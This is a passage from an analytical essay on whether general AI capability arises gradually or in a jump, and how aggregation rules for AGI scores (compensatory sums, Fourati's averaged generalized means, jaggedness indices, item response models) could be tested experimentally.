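Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that even if human ability did leap, AI need not follow the same course. Chimpanzees are bad at science and technology, he wrote, because natural selection hardly favored either skill. A fairly simple change could have made them much better at both, but would have brought little benefit to a chimpanzee living among other chimpanzees. When circumstances changed and such skills became more useful, our ancestors could improve quickly. The difference between chimpanzees and humans is much less dramatic at the tasks for which chimpanzees evolved.

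AI developers, by contrast, are always looking for useful capabilities. Christiano therefore expects them to find and exploit easy improvements early, while the results are still crude, so that usefulness grows continuously, even if quickly. The simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* fits his argument. Social learning brings little benefit when there is hardly any culture to learn, so a population has to cross a fitness valley, a stretch of evolution in which the intermediate forms do worse. Unlike natural selection, a company can plan ahead and spend years developing a component before it becomes useful.

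The best answer to Christiano is that developers don't optimise general capability directly either. They train models to predict text and pass tests, and an ability that this training doesn't reward could be as neglected as toolmaking was in chimpanzees. People can learn calculus even though their ancestors were never selected for it, so general ability can emerge from selection for something else.

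Ruthenis adds that such neglect could make the eventual jump larger. He argued in 2023 that developers had not really trained language models to pursue goals independently, although the models were already impressive in other ways. If someone then worked out how to train them to do this, the first general system would have far more computing power and knowledge than it needed. Under the mixed rule, the other components would already be near their maximum when the last one reached its threshold.

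Christiano anticipated part of this. He accepted that the abilities rewarded during a single training run can change suddenly, but he doubted that a whole industry would overlook something valuable for long. He seems right about that, but developers may know that an ability is valuable and still not know how to build it, as with long-term memory storage. Deliberate optimisation makes a late jump less likely but does not rule it out.

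### One lineage and a patchy record

Comparing people with chimpanzees exaggerates any jump in intelligence, because the species in between are extinct. The two lineages separated at least six million years ago. Fossil skulls show that our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over the last three million years. If *Homo erectus* were still alive, the difference between apes and people might look much more gradual. Comparing only the two living species can't show whether intelligence rose gradually or suddenly.

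We also can't tell from a single lineage which components were necessary. Our ancestors had grasping hands, long childhoods, large groups and increasingly good memories, and nobody can rerun human evolution without one of them. Crows and elephants help a little because they have some of these traits without the rest. But neither has become a general intelligence, so they can't show which traits we could have done without.

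The fact that we are the only such species is weak evidence that the step was difficult. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* questions whether human intelligence is as unique as people have assumed. The first species to build up a powerful culture may also have prevented others from doing so. According to *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language*, modern humans spread out of Africa around 70,000 years ago, and every competing human species had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago.

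The sparse record can make gradual change look sudden. Suppose evidence of bead-wearing is visible at 5 per cent of sites from one period and 50 per cent from a later one, and archaeologists have excavated ten sites from each. They have a 60 per cent chance of finding no beads from the earlier period, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding none from the later one. If they find beads only from the later period, bead-wearing will seem to have begun suddenly. More digging tends to push first appearances back, as it has in southern Africa. *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens* points out that fossils and ancient DNA, which could help to date biological changes, are extremely scarce for these periods.

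Archaeologists can't tell from a 100,000-year-old tool how much of its maker's skill was innate and how much was taught, and better excavation won't solve this problem. Modern people's memory and reasoning depend partly on words, numbers and schooling, so they are products of culture as well as causes of it. Larger brains may have made culture possible, or growing culture may have made larger brains a net advantage, and each probably contributed to the other.

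## How scores for general intelligence choose between the models

Neither human evolution nor tests of current AI settle how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Researchers who give a system a single score for general intelligence still have to decide, because combining several results into one number requires an aggregation rule. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 a score of 57 per cent, while Fourati gives it 24 per cent using nearly the same marks.

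### Ten marks and one total

Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten marks on tests that psychologists use on people:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about novel problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
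| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A score that adds up the marks is fully compensatory. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage had 30 per cent of the weight and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44.

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI is stricter than their measure of progress towards it, since only a score of 100 counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 analysis of AGI definitions, concludes that the systems they tested fail because the definition requires parity with a well-educated adult across the whole profile. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore use a compensatory rule to measure progress and something like a bottleneck rule to decide whether a system is AGI. The average, the geometric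 mean and the minimum all equal 100 when every ability has full marks, so the choice between them matters only for uneven systems that fall short, which include every system they have scored.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 points with no memory storage, and they recommend publishing all ten marks with it. But nobody seems to have published a full set of marks for a 2026 model. In August 2026 their project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) uses the same published marks to represent a frontier model. Google DeepMind has proposed its own list of the human abilities that an AGI should match, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

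People still claim AGI without such marks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), he gave no definition or test.

### A score that averages over the rules

Fourati objects that an ordinary average lets strengths hide a complete failure. The proposed alternative doesn't depend on a single compensability exponent. It averages the generalized mean, $M_p$, over every value of $p$ from −1 to 1:

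$$A = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p\,dp.$$

A system with equal marks for everything gets the same result at every $p$, so $A$ equals its ordinary average. An uneven system loses points as $p$ falls. Fourati reports these percentages:

| | $p=1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0$ | $p=-0.5$ | $p=-1$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

(An early version of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a total of 58, which Fourati uses.)

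The 16 at $p=0$ is odd, because GPT-5's zero for memory storage should bring the geometric mean to 0. It comes from Fourati's floor, which replaces the zero with one millionth of full marks. The tenth root of a millionth is about 0.25, the other nine marks contribute a factor of about 0.61, and the result is 15 per cent, or 16 with the slightly higher total. With other replacements, the published marks give quite different results:

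| What replaces the zero | Geometric mean | $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 22% |
| One billionth of full marks | 8% | 22% |
| One millionth | 15% | 23% |
| One hundredth | 39% | 36% |

Fourati suggests thinking of the replacement as the smallest competence a test could detect. No memory test can detect anything close to a millionth. Hendrycks and colleagues awarded only whole marks, so a model with one hundredth of full memory storage would probably have scored zero too. The geometric mean for GPT-5 is therefore close to meaningless. $A$ is less sensitive to the choice among tiny replacements, but only because half of its range contributes almost nothing with any of them.

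Fourati also chose the range, stopping at −1 because stricter rules would push uneven systems towards zero and hide real progress. With the replacement kept at one millionth, averaging from 0 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 45 per cent, and averaging from −3 to 1 would give it 12 per cent.

Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent for memory storage but is otherwise the same, to show how much the weakest ability matters. The first two rows below compare it with GPT-5, and the other rows make the same comparison for a system with full marks in everything else.

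| Marks | Average | $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57% | 23% |
| GPT-5 with 3 out of 10 for memory storage | 60% | 54% |
| Full marks, except 0 for memory storage | 90% | 38% |
| Full marks, except 3 for memory storage | 93% | 88% |

Fourati's measure ranks a GPT-5 with a poor memory above a system that has no lasting memory but is perfect at everything else. The average reverses that order, with a gap of 30 points. The nearest human equivalent of the system with no lasting memory is the patient H.M., who had an intact IQ but needed constant care. A score of 90 would overstate his independence, while a score of 38 would understate his ability to reason.

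The last two rows also show how much $A$ would depend on the grader. Suppose an otherwise perfect system keeps automatic notes on past conversations. $A$ rises from 38 to 88 if the grader gives the notes three marks as a form of memory storage, but stays at 38 if the grader dismisses them as a workaround. Hendrycks and colleagues, who are wary of workarounds, would probably give the notes little credit.

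Fourati also applies the geometric mean to the separate parts of each ability. GPT-5's score for reasoning falls from 70 to 19 per cent because it scored zero for adapting to unstated rules, which carries a tenth of the marks. Its score for hearing falls from 60 to about 1 per cent because it scored zero for telling speech sounds apart, keeping a beat and judging music. Fourati concludes that even 24 per cent is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. But using the geometric mean at this level treats every part as essential. Nobody has shown that every part is, and plenty of competent people can't keep a beat.

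### Does ARC-AGI-2 support the lower score?

To support the measure, Fourati compares it with results on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved about 18 per cent of the puzzles, and GPT-5 High, which uses less computing power, solved about 10 per cent. Both results are closer to 24 than to 58. GPT-4 scored about 6 per cent on another difficult test, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, and its $A$ is 7.

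The comparison is weak because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of an adult's abilities measure different things. One can also easily find a benchmark that matches almost any score. Fourati lists 17 results for GPT-5.1, a slightly later model. They include 1 per cent on MathArena Apex (very hard contest mathematics), 18 on ARC-AGI-2, 51 on a test of factual accuracy, 62 on a test with long texts and 94 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. Someone who preferred the ordinary average could have cited the test with long texts.

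ARC-AGI-2 scores then passed 90 per cent in 2026. On Fourati's measure, a system with no memory storage can't score above 38 per cent, however good it is at everything else. To reach 90 per cent, even an otherwise perfect system would need between three and four marks for memory storage. So if ARC-AGI-2 tracked the measure, memory storage would have had to improve a great deal first.

There is little sign that it did. In July, models still weren't improving with practice at Epoch AI's board game. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra discards its invented shorthand after each task, so the shorthand doesn't accumulate. Some newer systems keep notes between sessions, which might raise their scores slightly. But remembering earlier sessions gives a system no obvious advantage on ARC-AGI-2, because each puzzle comes with its own examples.

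The match in 2025 was therefore probably a coincidence. GPT-5 was bad at the puzzles for some other reason, most likely its reasoning or its vision, and its successors fixed that without a comparable improvement in lasting memory. This weakens the support that ARC-AGI-2 gives Fourati's measure, but it is hardly evidence against a memory bottleneck in other tasks, because a puzzle that takes a few minutes can't show whether memory limits a job that takes months.

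Another problem with the list of 17 benchmarks is that a low score can mean that the test is hard rather than that the ability is weak. Fourati's formula gives GPT-5.1 an $A$ of about 37 per cent on the full list, against an ordinary average of 58. Leaving out MathArena Apex, whose problems very few educated adults could solve, raises the average only to 62 but raises $A$ to 48. The rules that penalise low scores most are the most easily distorted by such hard tests.

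### Measuring unevenness

Comparing each result with human performance partly solves the problem of difficulty. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index of jaggedness that does this. They work at Google DeepMind. For each task $i$, they take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$, and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

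$$z_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

They cap $z_i$ at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The index is the standard deviation of the capped values across $N$ tasks, where $\bar z$ is their average:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}.$$

Their example compares two Google models on AIME 2025 and on the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Humans averaged 6.24 out of 15 on AIME (standard deviation 3.5) and 64.2 per cent on the puzzles (standard deviation 22.8).

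| Model | AIME | $z$ | Puzzles | $z$ | Average $z$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, $J$ is half the gap between their scores. $J$ fell because Gemini 3 Pro improved much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics. Morris and colleagues chose the two tasks to illustrate the method, so the example isn't evidence that AI in general is getting less jagged.

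The index measures how uneven a system's abilities are, not how capable it is. A system that is equally bad at everything has a $J$ of 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have reached 0 by becoming as bad at mathematics as it was at the puzzles. If Gemini 3 Pro had solved all 15 AIME problems, its $J$ would have risen from 0.91 to 1.01, even though none of its scores would have fallen.

$J$ also doesn't show whether unevenness does any harm. On a bottleneck model, a jagged system should do worse at composite tasks than an even one with the same average, while on a fully compensatory model with equal weights it should do just as well. The index contains no composite tasks, so it is compatible with both. Morris and colleagues suggest also measuring jaggedness for an AI model together with its tools. That could show whether the tools make up for the weak spots, but not whether the weak spots had limited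 the AI model's performance.

The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. For AIME, the baseline is a group of experts. Ordinary adults would score much lower, so comparing both models with them would make the models look better at mathematics and therefore more jagged.

### Common scales and acceptable trade-offs

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, distinguishes whether scores share a common scale from whether a gain on one may make up for a loss on another. Converting every score to a number from 0 to 100 doesn't create a common scale. Nobody knows whether one point for hearing represents as much ability as one point for reasoning.

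Equal weights don't give components equal influence either, as Reynolds points out, because some scores vary more than others. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, reasoning accounts for 7 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, mathematics for 6 and hearing for 6. Speed and both kinds of long-term memory account for none, though each has a tenth of the weight.

Whether one score may offset another depends on how the total will be used. Reynolds invents a law firm that wants an AI system to draft research memos, which a lawyer then reviews. The firm will accept defects in up to 3 per cent of the final memos. In the made-up results, 1 memo in 200 is defective when the question is about ending a contract, and 18 in 200 when it is about how much notice an employee should get. If nine in ten questions were of the easier kind, the overall rate would be 1.35 per cent, within the limit, even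 though 9 per cent of the memos about notice were defective. Reynolds therefore judges the two kinds separately. He also lets the firm treat a citation that leads nowhere as a red line, which good work elsewhere cannot offset.

A total score can also stay nearly the same while the scores that make it up change a lot. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, a model's average score changed by less than one percentage point, but its scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points on average, some up and some down.

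Finally, a score may not predict anything beyond the test. Reynolds describes a study by Jung and colleagues that ranked language models with psychological questionnaires designed for people. The rankings didn't match how the models behaved in related tasks, and for sexism and racism the questionnaire ranking was the reverse of the behavioral one. The tests that Hendrycks and colleagues adapted may be better predictors because they measure abilities rather than attitudes, but tests that are useful for people aren't necessarily useful for AI.

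### Setting a rule and finding one

The law firm's red line is a decision about what the firm will accept, and a firm can set one whether or not a weak component actually creates a bottleneck. A driving examiner may fail anyone who goes through a red light, however well they park, but we can't infer from that policy whether careful drivers make up for poor eyesight by slowing down.

The scores for general intelligence are closer to the examiner's policy. Hendrycks and colleagues chose to add the marks, and Fourati chose to average over a range of stricter rules. Each may have good reasons, such as rewarding breadth or discouraging developers from neglecting a weakness. GPT-5 scores 57 per cent under the first method and 24 per cent under the second, although its capabilities are the same. Both methods calculate overall competence from the marks themselves, so no set of marks could show that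 either uses the wrong rule.

Either formula could still be used as a hypothesis about performance, if performance is measured separately. Giving GPT-5 three marks' worth of lasting memory should improve its overall competence by about 5% if the average is right, but should more than double it if Fourati's measure is right.

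## How the two models could be tested

Researchers can test an aggregation rule by changing one component and measuring overall performance separately, since the bottleneck and compensatory models predict different results. Joint growth, in which components help one another improve, is compatible with either rule, so it mostly predicts how the other components will change.

| | Bottleneck | Compensatory | Joint growth |
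|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the weakest component | Large gain in competence | Gain depends on the component's weight, not on its being the weakest | Other components then improve faster |
| Raise the strongest component | Little or no gain | As large a gain as for the weakest, if the weights are equal | Other components then improve faster |
| Remove one component | Competence collapses | Competence falls by that component's share | Other components then improve more slowly |
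| Timing of overall competence | When the last component reaches its threshold | When the weighted total is high enough, even if one component lags | Components become adequate at about the same time |

### Changing one component at a time

Suppose a system has two components, at 0.4 and 0.9, and researchers can add 0.1 to either or both.

| Rule | At the start | Weaker raised to 0.5 | Stronger raised to 1.0 | Both raised |
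|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The sum rises by the same amount whichever component improves, while the minimum rises only when the weaker one does. The product rises by 0.09 when the weaker component improves and by 0.04 when the stronger one does.

To rule out a sum that gives the weaker component more weight, researchers need a second system with the scores reversed, 0.9 and 0.4 instead of 0.4 and 0.9. Zhong and colleagues did not have one. If the sum's weights are 0.7 and 0.3, improving the first component helps more in both systems. Under the product or the minimum, improving the weaker component helps more, which is the first component in one system and the second in the other.

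Researchers could run a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of two or more changes. They could take a model with public weights and make four versions: one unchanged, one with a searchable store of notes from earlier sessions, one with extra training in planning, and one with both. All four would attempt composite tasks that need memory and planning, such as running a small project over twenty sessions in which early decisions limit later ones. The tasks should be held out, meaning nothing like them appears in the training data.

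The researchers would also have to score the composite tasks independently of the components. Okawa and colleagues trained three classifiers to recognise shape, size and colour, and defined a picture's accuracy as the product of the three classifiers' probabilities. This was a reasonable way to follow their generator's progress, but it can't test the product rule because the score follows that rule by definition. To test the rule, someone would have to judge each picture as a whole.

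The size of the experiment depends mostly on how far the researchers can move the components. If the product in the table above is the chance of success, the two single improvements lead to success rates of 45 and 40 per cent. For that difference to be twice its standard error, each version has to attempt nearly 800 tasks. The interaction, which is the amount by which the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains, is only one percentage point and would take nearly 40,000. It is much easier to detect if both components start at 0.4 and rise to 0.9:

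| Rule | Neither raised | One raised | Both raised | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 40% | 65% | 90% | 0 points |
| Product | 16% | 36% | 81% | 25 points |
| Minimum | 40% | 40% | 90% | 50 points |

About 50 tasks per version would then be enough to detect the interaction under the product rule. But the researchers should train several copies of each version, since Zhao and colleagues found that chance alone can determine whether a small model learns a task.

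Training often changes more than one ability. Even Zhong and colleagues' written instructions for Spanish affected image recognition. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tried a prompt that told models to think about which states a plan must pass through and which it can reach. On tasks that depend on this reasoning, the prompt helped most of the Qwen models tested but made all three Gemma 4 models worse. Researchers should therefore measure every component after each change and put the measured levels, rather than the intended ones, into the competing rules.

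The tests also need control versions of the AI system. One could receive the same amount of training on unrelated text. Another could have a store of notes from somebody else's project, to show whether any improvement comes from having the right memories or just from having extra text.

Removing a component is cleaner if it is a piece of software, such as a store of notes, because switching it off leaves the model's weights unchanged. But compensation may take time, as it did for the three young people with early brain damage, so the researchers should retest the system after it has had time to adapt.

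The same approach can test for joint growth, which correlations alone can't distinguish from a common cause. Researchers would strengthen planning in one copy of a model and leave another copy alone, then give both the same training in a second ability, such as programming. If planning helps programming grow, the first copy should learn programming faster or reach a higher level. When the strength of help in the mutualism equation is 0.5, holding one component 0.2 higher raises the other's final level by 0.1. The researchers would then swap the two abilities and repeat the experiment, because mutualism requires help in both directions.

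### Two formulas for a right answer

Nobody can retrain a closed model at will, and researchers certainly can't remove people's memories. They can still compare how well the two models fit existing test results. Item response theory, which the designers of exams such as TOEFL use, estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions from right and wrong answers. For a question that needs two abilities, the compensatory version gives the chance of a right answer as

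$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + d)}},$$

and the noncompensatory version gives it as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_1(\theta_1-b_1)}} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_2(\theta_2-b_2)}}.$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the person's abilities, with 0 as the average. The slopes $a_1$ and $a_2$ set how much each ability matters, $d$ is the overall easiness of the question, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are its difficulty for each ability. Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, give the example of solving $x/5 + 3/10 = 2x$, which a learner can't do without understanding both fractions and equations. (The second formula is a product, so despite its name it allows a little compensation.)

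Suppose both slopes are 1 and $d$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are all 0. Under the first formula, a person with abilities of 2 and −2 has a 50 per cent chance, as does a person with abilities of 0 and 0. Under the second, the person with abilities of 2 and −2 has a chance of 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10.5 per cent, and the person with abilities of 0 and 0 has a chance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent.

Part of this gap exists only because the second formula makes the question harder for everyone. A fairer comparison lowers $b_1$ and $b_2$ to −0.88, so that the even person succeeds half the time under both formulas, and reduces the slopes in the first formula to 0.6.

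| Abilities | Compensatory | Noncompensatory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 92% | 90% |
| 1 and 1 | 77% | 75% |
| 0 and 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 and −1 | 23% | 22% |
| −2 and −2 | 8% | 6% |
| 1 and −1 | 50% | 41% |
| 2 and −2 | 50% | 23% |

The two formulas are almost impossible to tell apart using people who are equally good at both abilities, because one number describes both of their abilities and both formulas rise with that number. Testing whether strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other requires people or AI systems that are better at one than the other.

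Spray, Davey and colleagues (1990), in *Comparison of Two Logistic Multidimensional Item Response Theory Models*, matched the two models for difficulty on a 20-question test and calculated how many total scores from each they would need to tell the models apart reliably. They would need 1,678 if the abilities were unrelated and 15,311 if the abilities had a correlation of 0.75. Individual answers contain only slightly more information than totals. Even an ideal observer with all the relevant information could correctly guess which model had produced an answer at most 60 per cent of the time.

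Language models are close to the harder case, because test scores have an average correlation of 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's data and Krakauer's sample shows a strong general factor. Collecting more leaderboard scores is therefore an inefficient way to choose between the two models. A better approach would be to look for systems with very uneven abilities, or to build some by training copies of one model on different things.

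Researchers don't have to choose between the two extremes. Spray and colleagues combine both formulas in one:

$$P = \frac{e^{f_1+f_2}}{1+e^{f_1+f_2}+\mu\,(e^{f_1}+e^{f_2})},$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the amounts by which each ability exceeds the difficulty, multiplied by the slopes. When $\mu$ is 0 the formula is compensatory, and when it is 1 it is noncompensatory. The person with abilities of 2 and −2 in the first example has a 50 per cent chance at 0, 17 per cent at 0.5 and 10.5 per cent at 1. On simulated answers, the estimates of $\mu$ were close to the true values, although the errors grew as the abilities became more correlated.

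Most researchers use the compensatory formula, partly because the bottleneck formula's parameters are "notoriously difficult to accurately estimate" (Wang and Nydick, 2014, *Comparing Two Algorithms for Calibrating the Restricted Non-Compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model*). Using the wrong formula does little harm on average. But Tamano and colleagues show that when strength in one skill can't offset weakness in another, the compensatory formula underestimates the stronger skill of uneven learners. If the same happens with AI, a system that reasons well but fails composite tasks because of poor memory will get too low a score for reasoning.

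Huang and colleagues fitted both kinds of formula to the answers of 11 language models on 1,040 planning questions. The models answered directly or after step-by-step reasoning, and some answered using scratch files to record their search. The first two columns below measure how well each formula fits, with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower values are better. The last column gives the share of held-out answers that the formula correctly classified as right or wrong.

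| Formula | AIC | BIC | Held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 21,245 | 21,460 | 84.7% |
| Two abilities, compensatory | 23,033 | 23,462 | 84.7% |
| Two abilities, noncompensatory | 20,978 | 21,408 | 86.1% |

They conclude that planning draws on two abilities that can't fully make up for each other. One is working out whether an action is possible and what it would change. The other is working out which goals are reachable and what any plan must pass through. The first ability improved with larger models and step-by-step reasoning, while the second hardly changed.

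However, the comparison was unfair to the compensatory formula. Huang and colleagues left out the slopes and added the two abilities together, which in effect leaves only one ability. Unlike their noncompensatory formula, their compensatory formula couldn't represent a question that depends more on one ability than on the other. The noncompensatory formula's better fit may therefore show only that there are two abilities. The BIC result is also fragile, because BIC penalises parameters more heavily as the sample grows. The published figures imply a sample size of nine, which is fewer than the number of models. With a sample size of ten or more, the one-ability formula would have had the better BIC. The improvement of 1.4 points on held-out answers is better evidence, but it is small.

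The scratch files provide a more direct test. They let a model record the states it had visited and the dead ends it had reached. This workaround should have helped with the second ability, but for seven of the eight models that could use the files properly, overall accuracy was no better than with step-by-step reasoning alone.

### Looking for an empty corner

Necessary condition analysis, which the management researcher Jan Dul introduced in 2016, tests whether high performance ever occurs when a particular component is low. Dul (2026), in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, gives the example of a university that admits nobody without a high school diploma, however motivated they are. To apply the method to AI, researchers would plot each system as a point, with memory on the horizontal axis and overall competence on the vertical axis. If competence requires memory, the upper left corner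 will be empty.

A line along the edge of the empty region shows how much memory each level of competence seems to require. The share of the plot above the line measures how strongly memory limits competence. Under both the minimum rule and the product rule, competence can't exceed memory, so half the plot is empty.

A plain average also leaves an empty corner, because the other components can't score above 1. With two components, a system with no memory can score at most 0.5, and the empty corner covers a quarter of the plot. With ten components, it can score up to 0.9, and the corner covers only a twentieth. An empty corner is therefore evidence of a bottleneck only if it is larger than an average would leave. The most informative systems to test are those with almost no memory and high scores on every other component.

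A study may include too few systems with poor memory to find an exception. If 5 per cent of such systems could do well on the composite tasks, a study of 20 of them would have a 36 per cent chance of finding none that did. With 60, the chance falls to 5 per cent. Researchers also have to decide how many exceptions to allow. ERIM's *What is QCA?*, from a research institute at Erasmus University, mentions a suggested limit of 5 per cent of all cases. But if only five systems in a hundred have poor memory, all five could succeed without breaking that limit. A limit based on the number of systems with poor memory would be more sensible.

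A point in the empty corner can be more informative than the gap around it, because one well-documented system with poor memory and wide competence would refute the claim that memory is strictly necessary. Dul notes that failing to find a necessary condition is valuable because it shows that something else can compensate for the missing factor. Researchers would have to check that the system's memory really was poor, though, since a low test score doesn't prove that a component is missing. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from models' internal states whether a proposed answer was valid. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the models' own verdicts, so a model can evidently have information that it fails to use in its answers.

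### Predicting the date

In a forecasting test, forecasters would publish in advance a list of components, how to measure each one, its viability threshold, and the success rate that counts as competence on a set of composite tasks. They could estimate the thresholds from older tasks but would have to make their predictions about new ones.

Suppose the threshold for every component is 0.7.

| | Level now | Gain per year | Reaches 0.7 |
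|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.80 | 0.05 | Already there |
| Tool use | 0.60 | 0.10 | In 1 year |
| Memory | 0.10 | 0.15 | In 4 years |
| Average of the three | 0.50 | 0.10 | In 2 years |

A forecaster who believes in a bottleneck expects competence in four years, when memory becomes adequate. One who believes that the components compensate equally for one another, and that an average of 0.7 is enough, expects it in two years. A third ignores the components and extends the trend in the success rate on the composite tasks. If that rate rose from 4 to 6 per cent over the last year, and the odds of success keep growing by the same proportion each year, it will reach 50 per cent in about six and a half years.

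The single-trend forecast is an important comparison because it only extends one line. If adding data on memory and tool use doesn't improve on its predictions, the list of components isn't useful for forecasting. The bottleneck model implies that these data should improve predictions a great deal, because success on the composite tasks gives little warning of later gains while one component is still missing.

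One correctly predicted date would be weak evidence, so the test needs many composite tasks with different last components. If the bottleneck forecast were no better than the compensatory forecast, it would be closer on at least 15 of 20 tasks only about 2 per cent of the time. That calculation assumes the tasks are independent, but a single new AI model might complete several at once.

Forecasters must also fix the list in advance, because a long list makes it too easy to find an explanation afterwards. Suppose 23 candidate components, the number on Bakshi's list, each cross their thresholds at random times over ten years. There is a 69 per cent chance that at least one crosses within three months of any given date. Whenever competence arrived, someone could probably point to a component that had just become adequate.

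Researchers could try the method on small networks first, where they can control when the network learns each component. Okawa and colleagues varied how often particular pictures appeared in the training data. About ten large blue circles were enough for their generator to learn colour quickly, but it learned shape only after the number of large red triangles passed a threshold. Since colour was the last component the generator needed for small blue triangles, a forecaster could predict that adding blue pictures of other shapes would make it learn colour and produce those triangles earlier, both by about the same number of passes through the data. More training on shape should make no difference. Each run would test both predictions, and the networks are small enough for researchers to do many runs.

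### Interactions that a new scale removes

Even a perfectly run factorial experiment may not settle the question, because the interaction can depend on the scale used to measure performance. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made this point about memory experiments. If people's accuracy falls more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another, they don't necessarily forget faster in that condition, because accuracy may not be proportional to the quality of the stored information. Depending on how accuracy relates to quality, the information could have decayed equally fast in both conditions, or even faster in the condition where accuracy fell less.

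The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a model succeeds on 20 per cent of composite tasks when unchanged, 40 per cent with either memory or training added, and 80 per cent with both.

| Measure of performance | Benefit of training without added memory | Benefit of training with added memory |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20 points | 40 points |
| Logarithm of the success rate | One doubling | One doubling |
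| Attempts needed per success, on average | 2.5 fewer | 1.25 fewer |

Training is more valuable with memory than without it on the first measure, equally valuable on the second and less valuable on the third, although the results are the same. Psychologists call an interaction removable if it disappears under some rescaling that keeps the results in the same order.

Loftus identified the two kinds of interaction that survive any such rescaling. In one, the order of the results reverses between conditions. In the other, two results that differ in one condition are equal in another. A strict minimum produces the second kind, which survives because no rescaling can make equal results differ. For example, raising planning from 0.6 to 0.9 has no effect if memory is at 0.3, but it helps if memory is at 0.9.

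The distinction between the two models is less secure for anything short of a strict minimum, because a generalized mean with any finite compensability exponent is a sum on a different scale. An exponent of −20 gives nearly the same results as the minimum, and no experiment is precise enough to distinguish a tiny gain from none.

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by choosing scales with a practical meaning before they see the results. They could measure overall competence as the share of real jobs completed, and each component by the cost of improving it. They could then test whether a thousand dollars spent on planning adds as many completed jobs when memory is poor as when it is good. The result would apply only at current prices, but a developer could use it to decide what to work on.

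Researchers can also check a scale on a separate problem. Birnbaum (1974) studied how people judge someone described by two adjectives, and found interactions that a rescaling could have removed. So he also asked people to rate the difference in likableness between pairs of single adjectives. These ratings fitted a subtraction model, which suggested that the rating scale was sound. In another experiment, the order of people's judgements was inconsistent with any additive model, and he concluded that the interactions were real. For AI, researchers could first score pairs of unrelated jobs, where the scores should add up. If they don't, a failure to add up on composite tasks would be only weak evidence of an interaction.

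Floors and ceilings cause a similar problem. For example, memory and training might each add 3 to the total in the exponent of the compensatory item-response formula.

| Composite tasks | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 0.2% | 5% | 50% |
| Fairly easy | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |

On the hard tasks, the result looks like a bottleneck because neither improvement helps much alone. On the easy ones, the second improvement seems almost useless. Using only one kind of task would therefore be misleading, but using both can help distinguish the models. Under the compensatory formula, the interaction in success rates is positive on hard tasks and negative on easy ones. Under the noncompensatory formula, it is never negative because it equals the product of the improvements in the two factors.

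### Results that would count against each view

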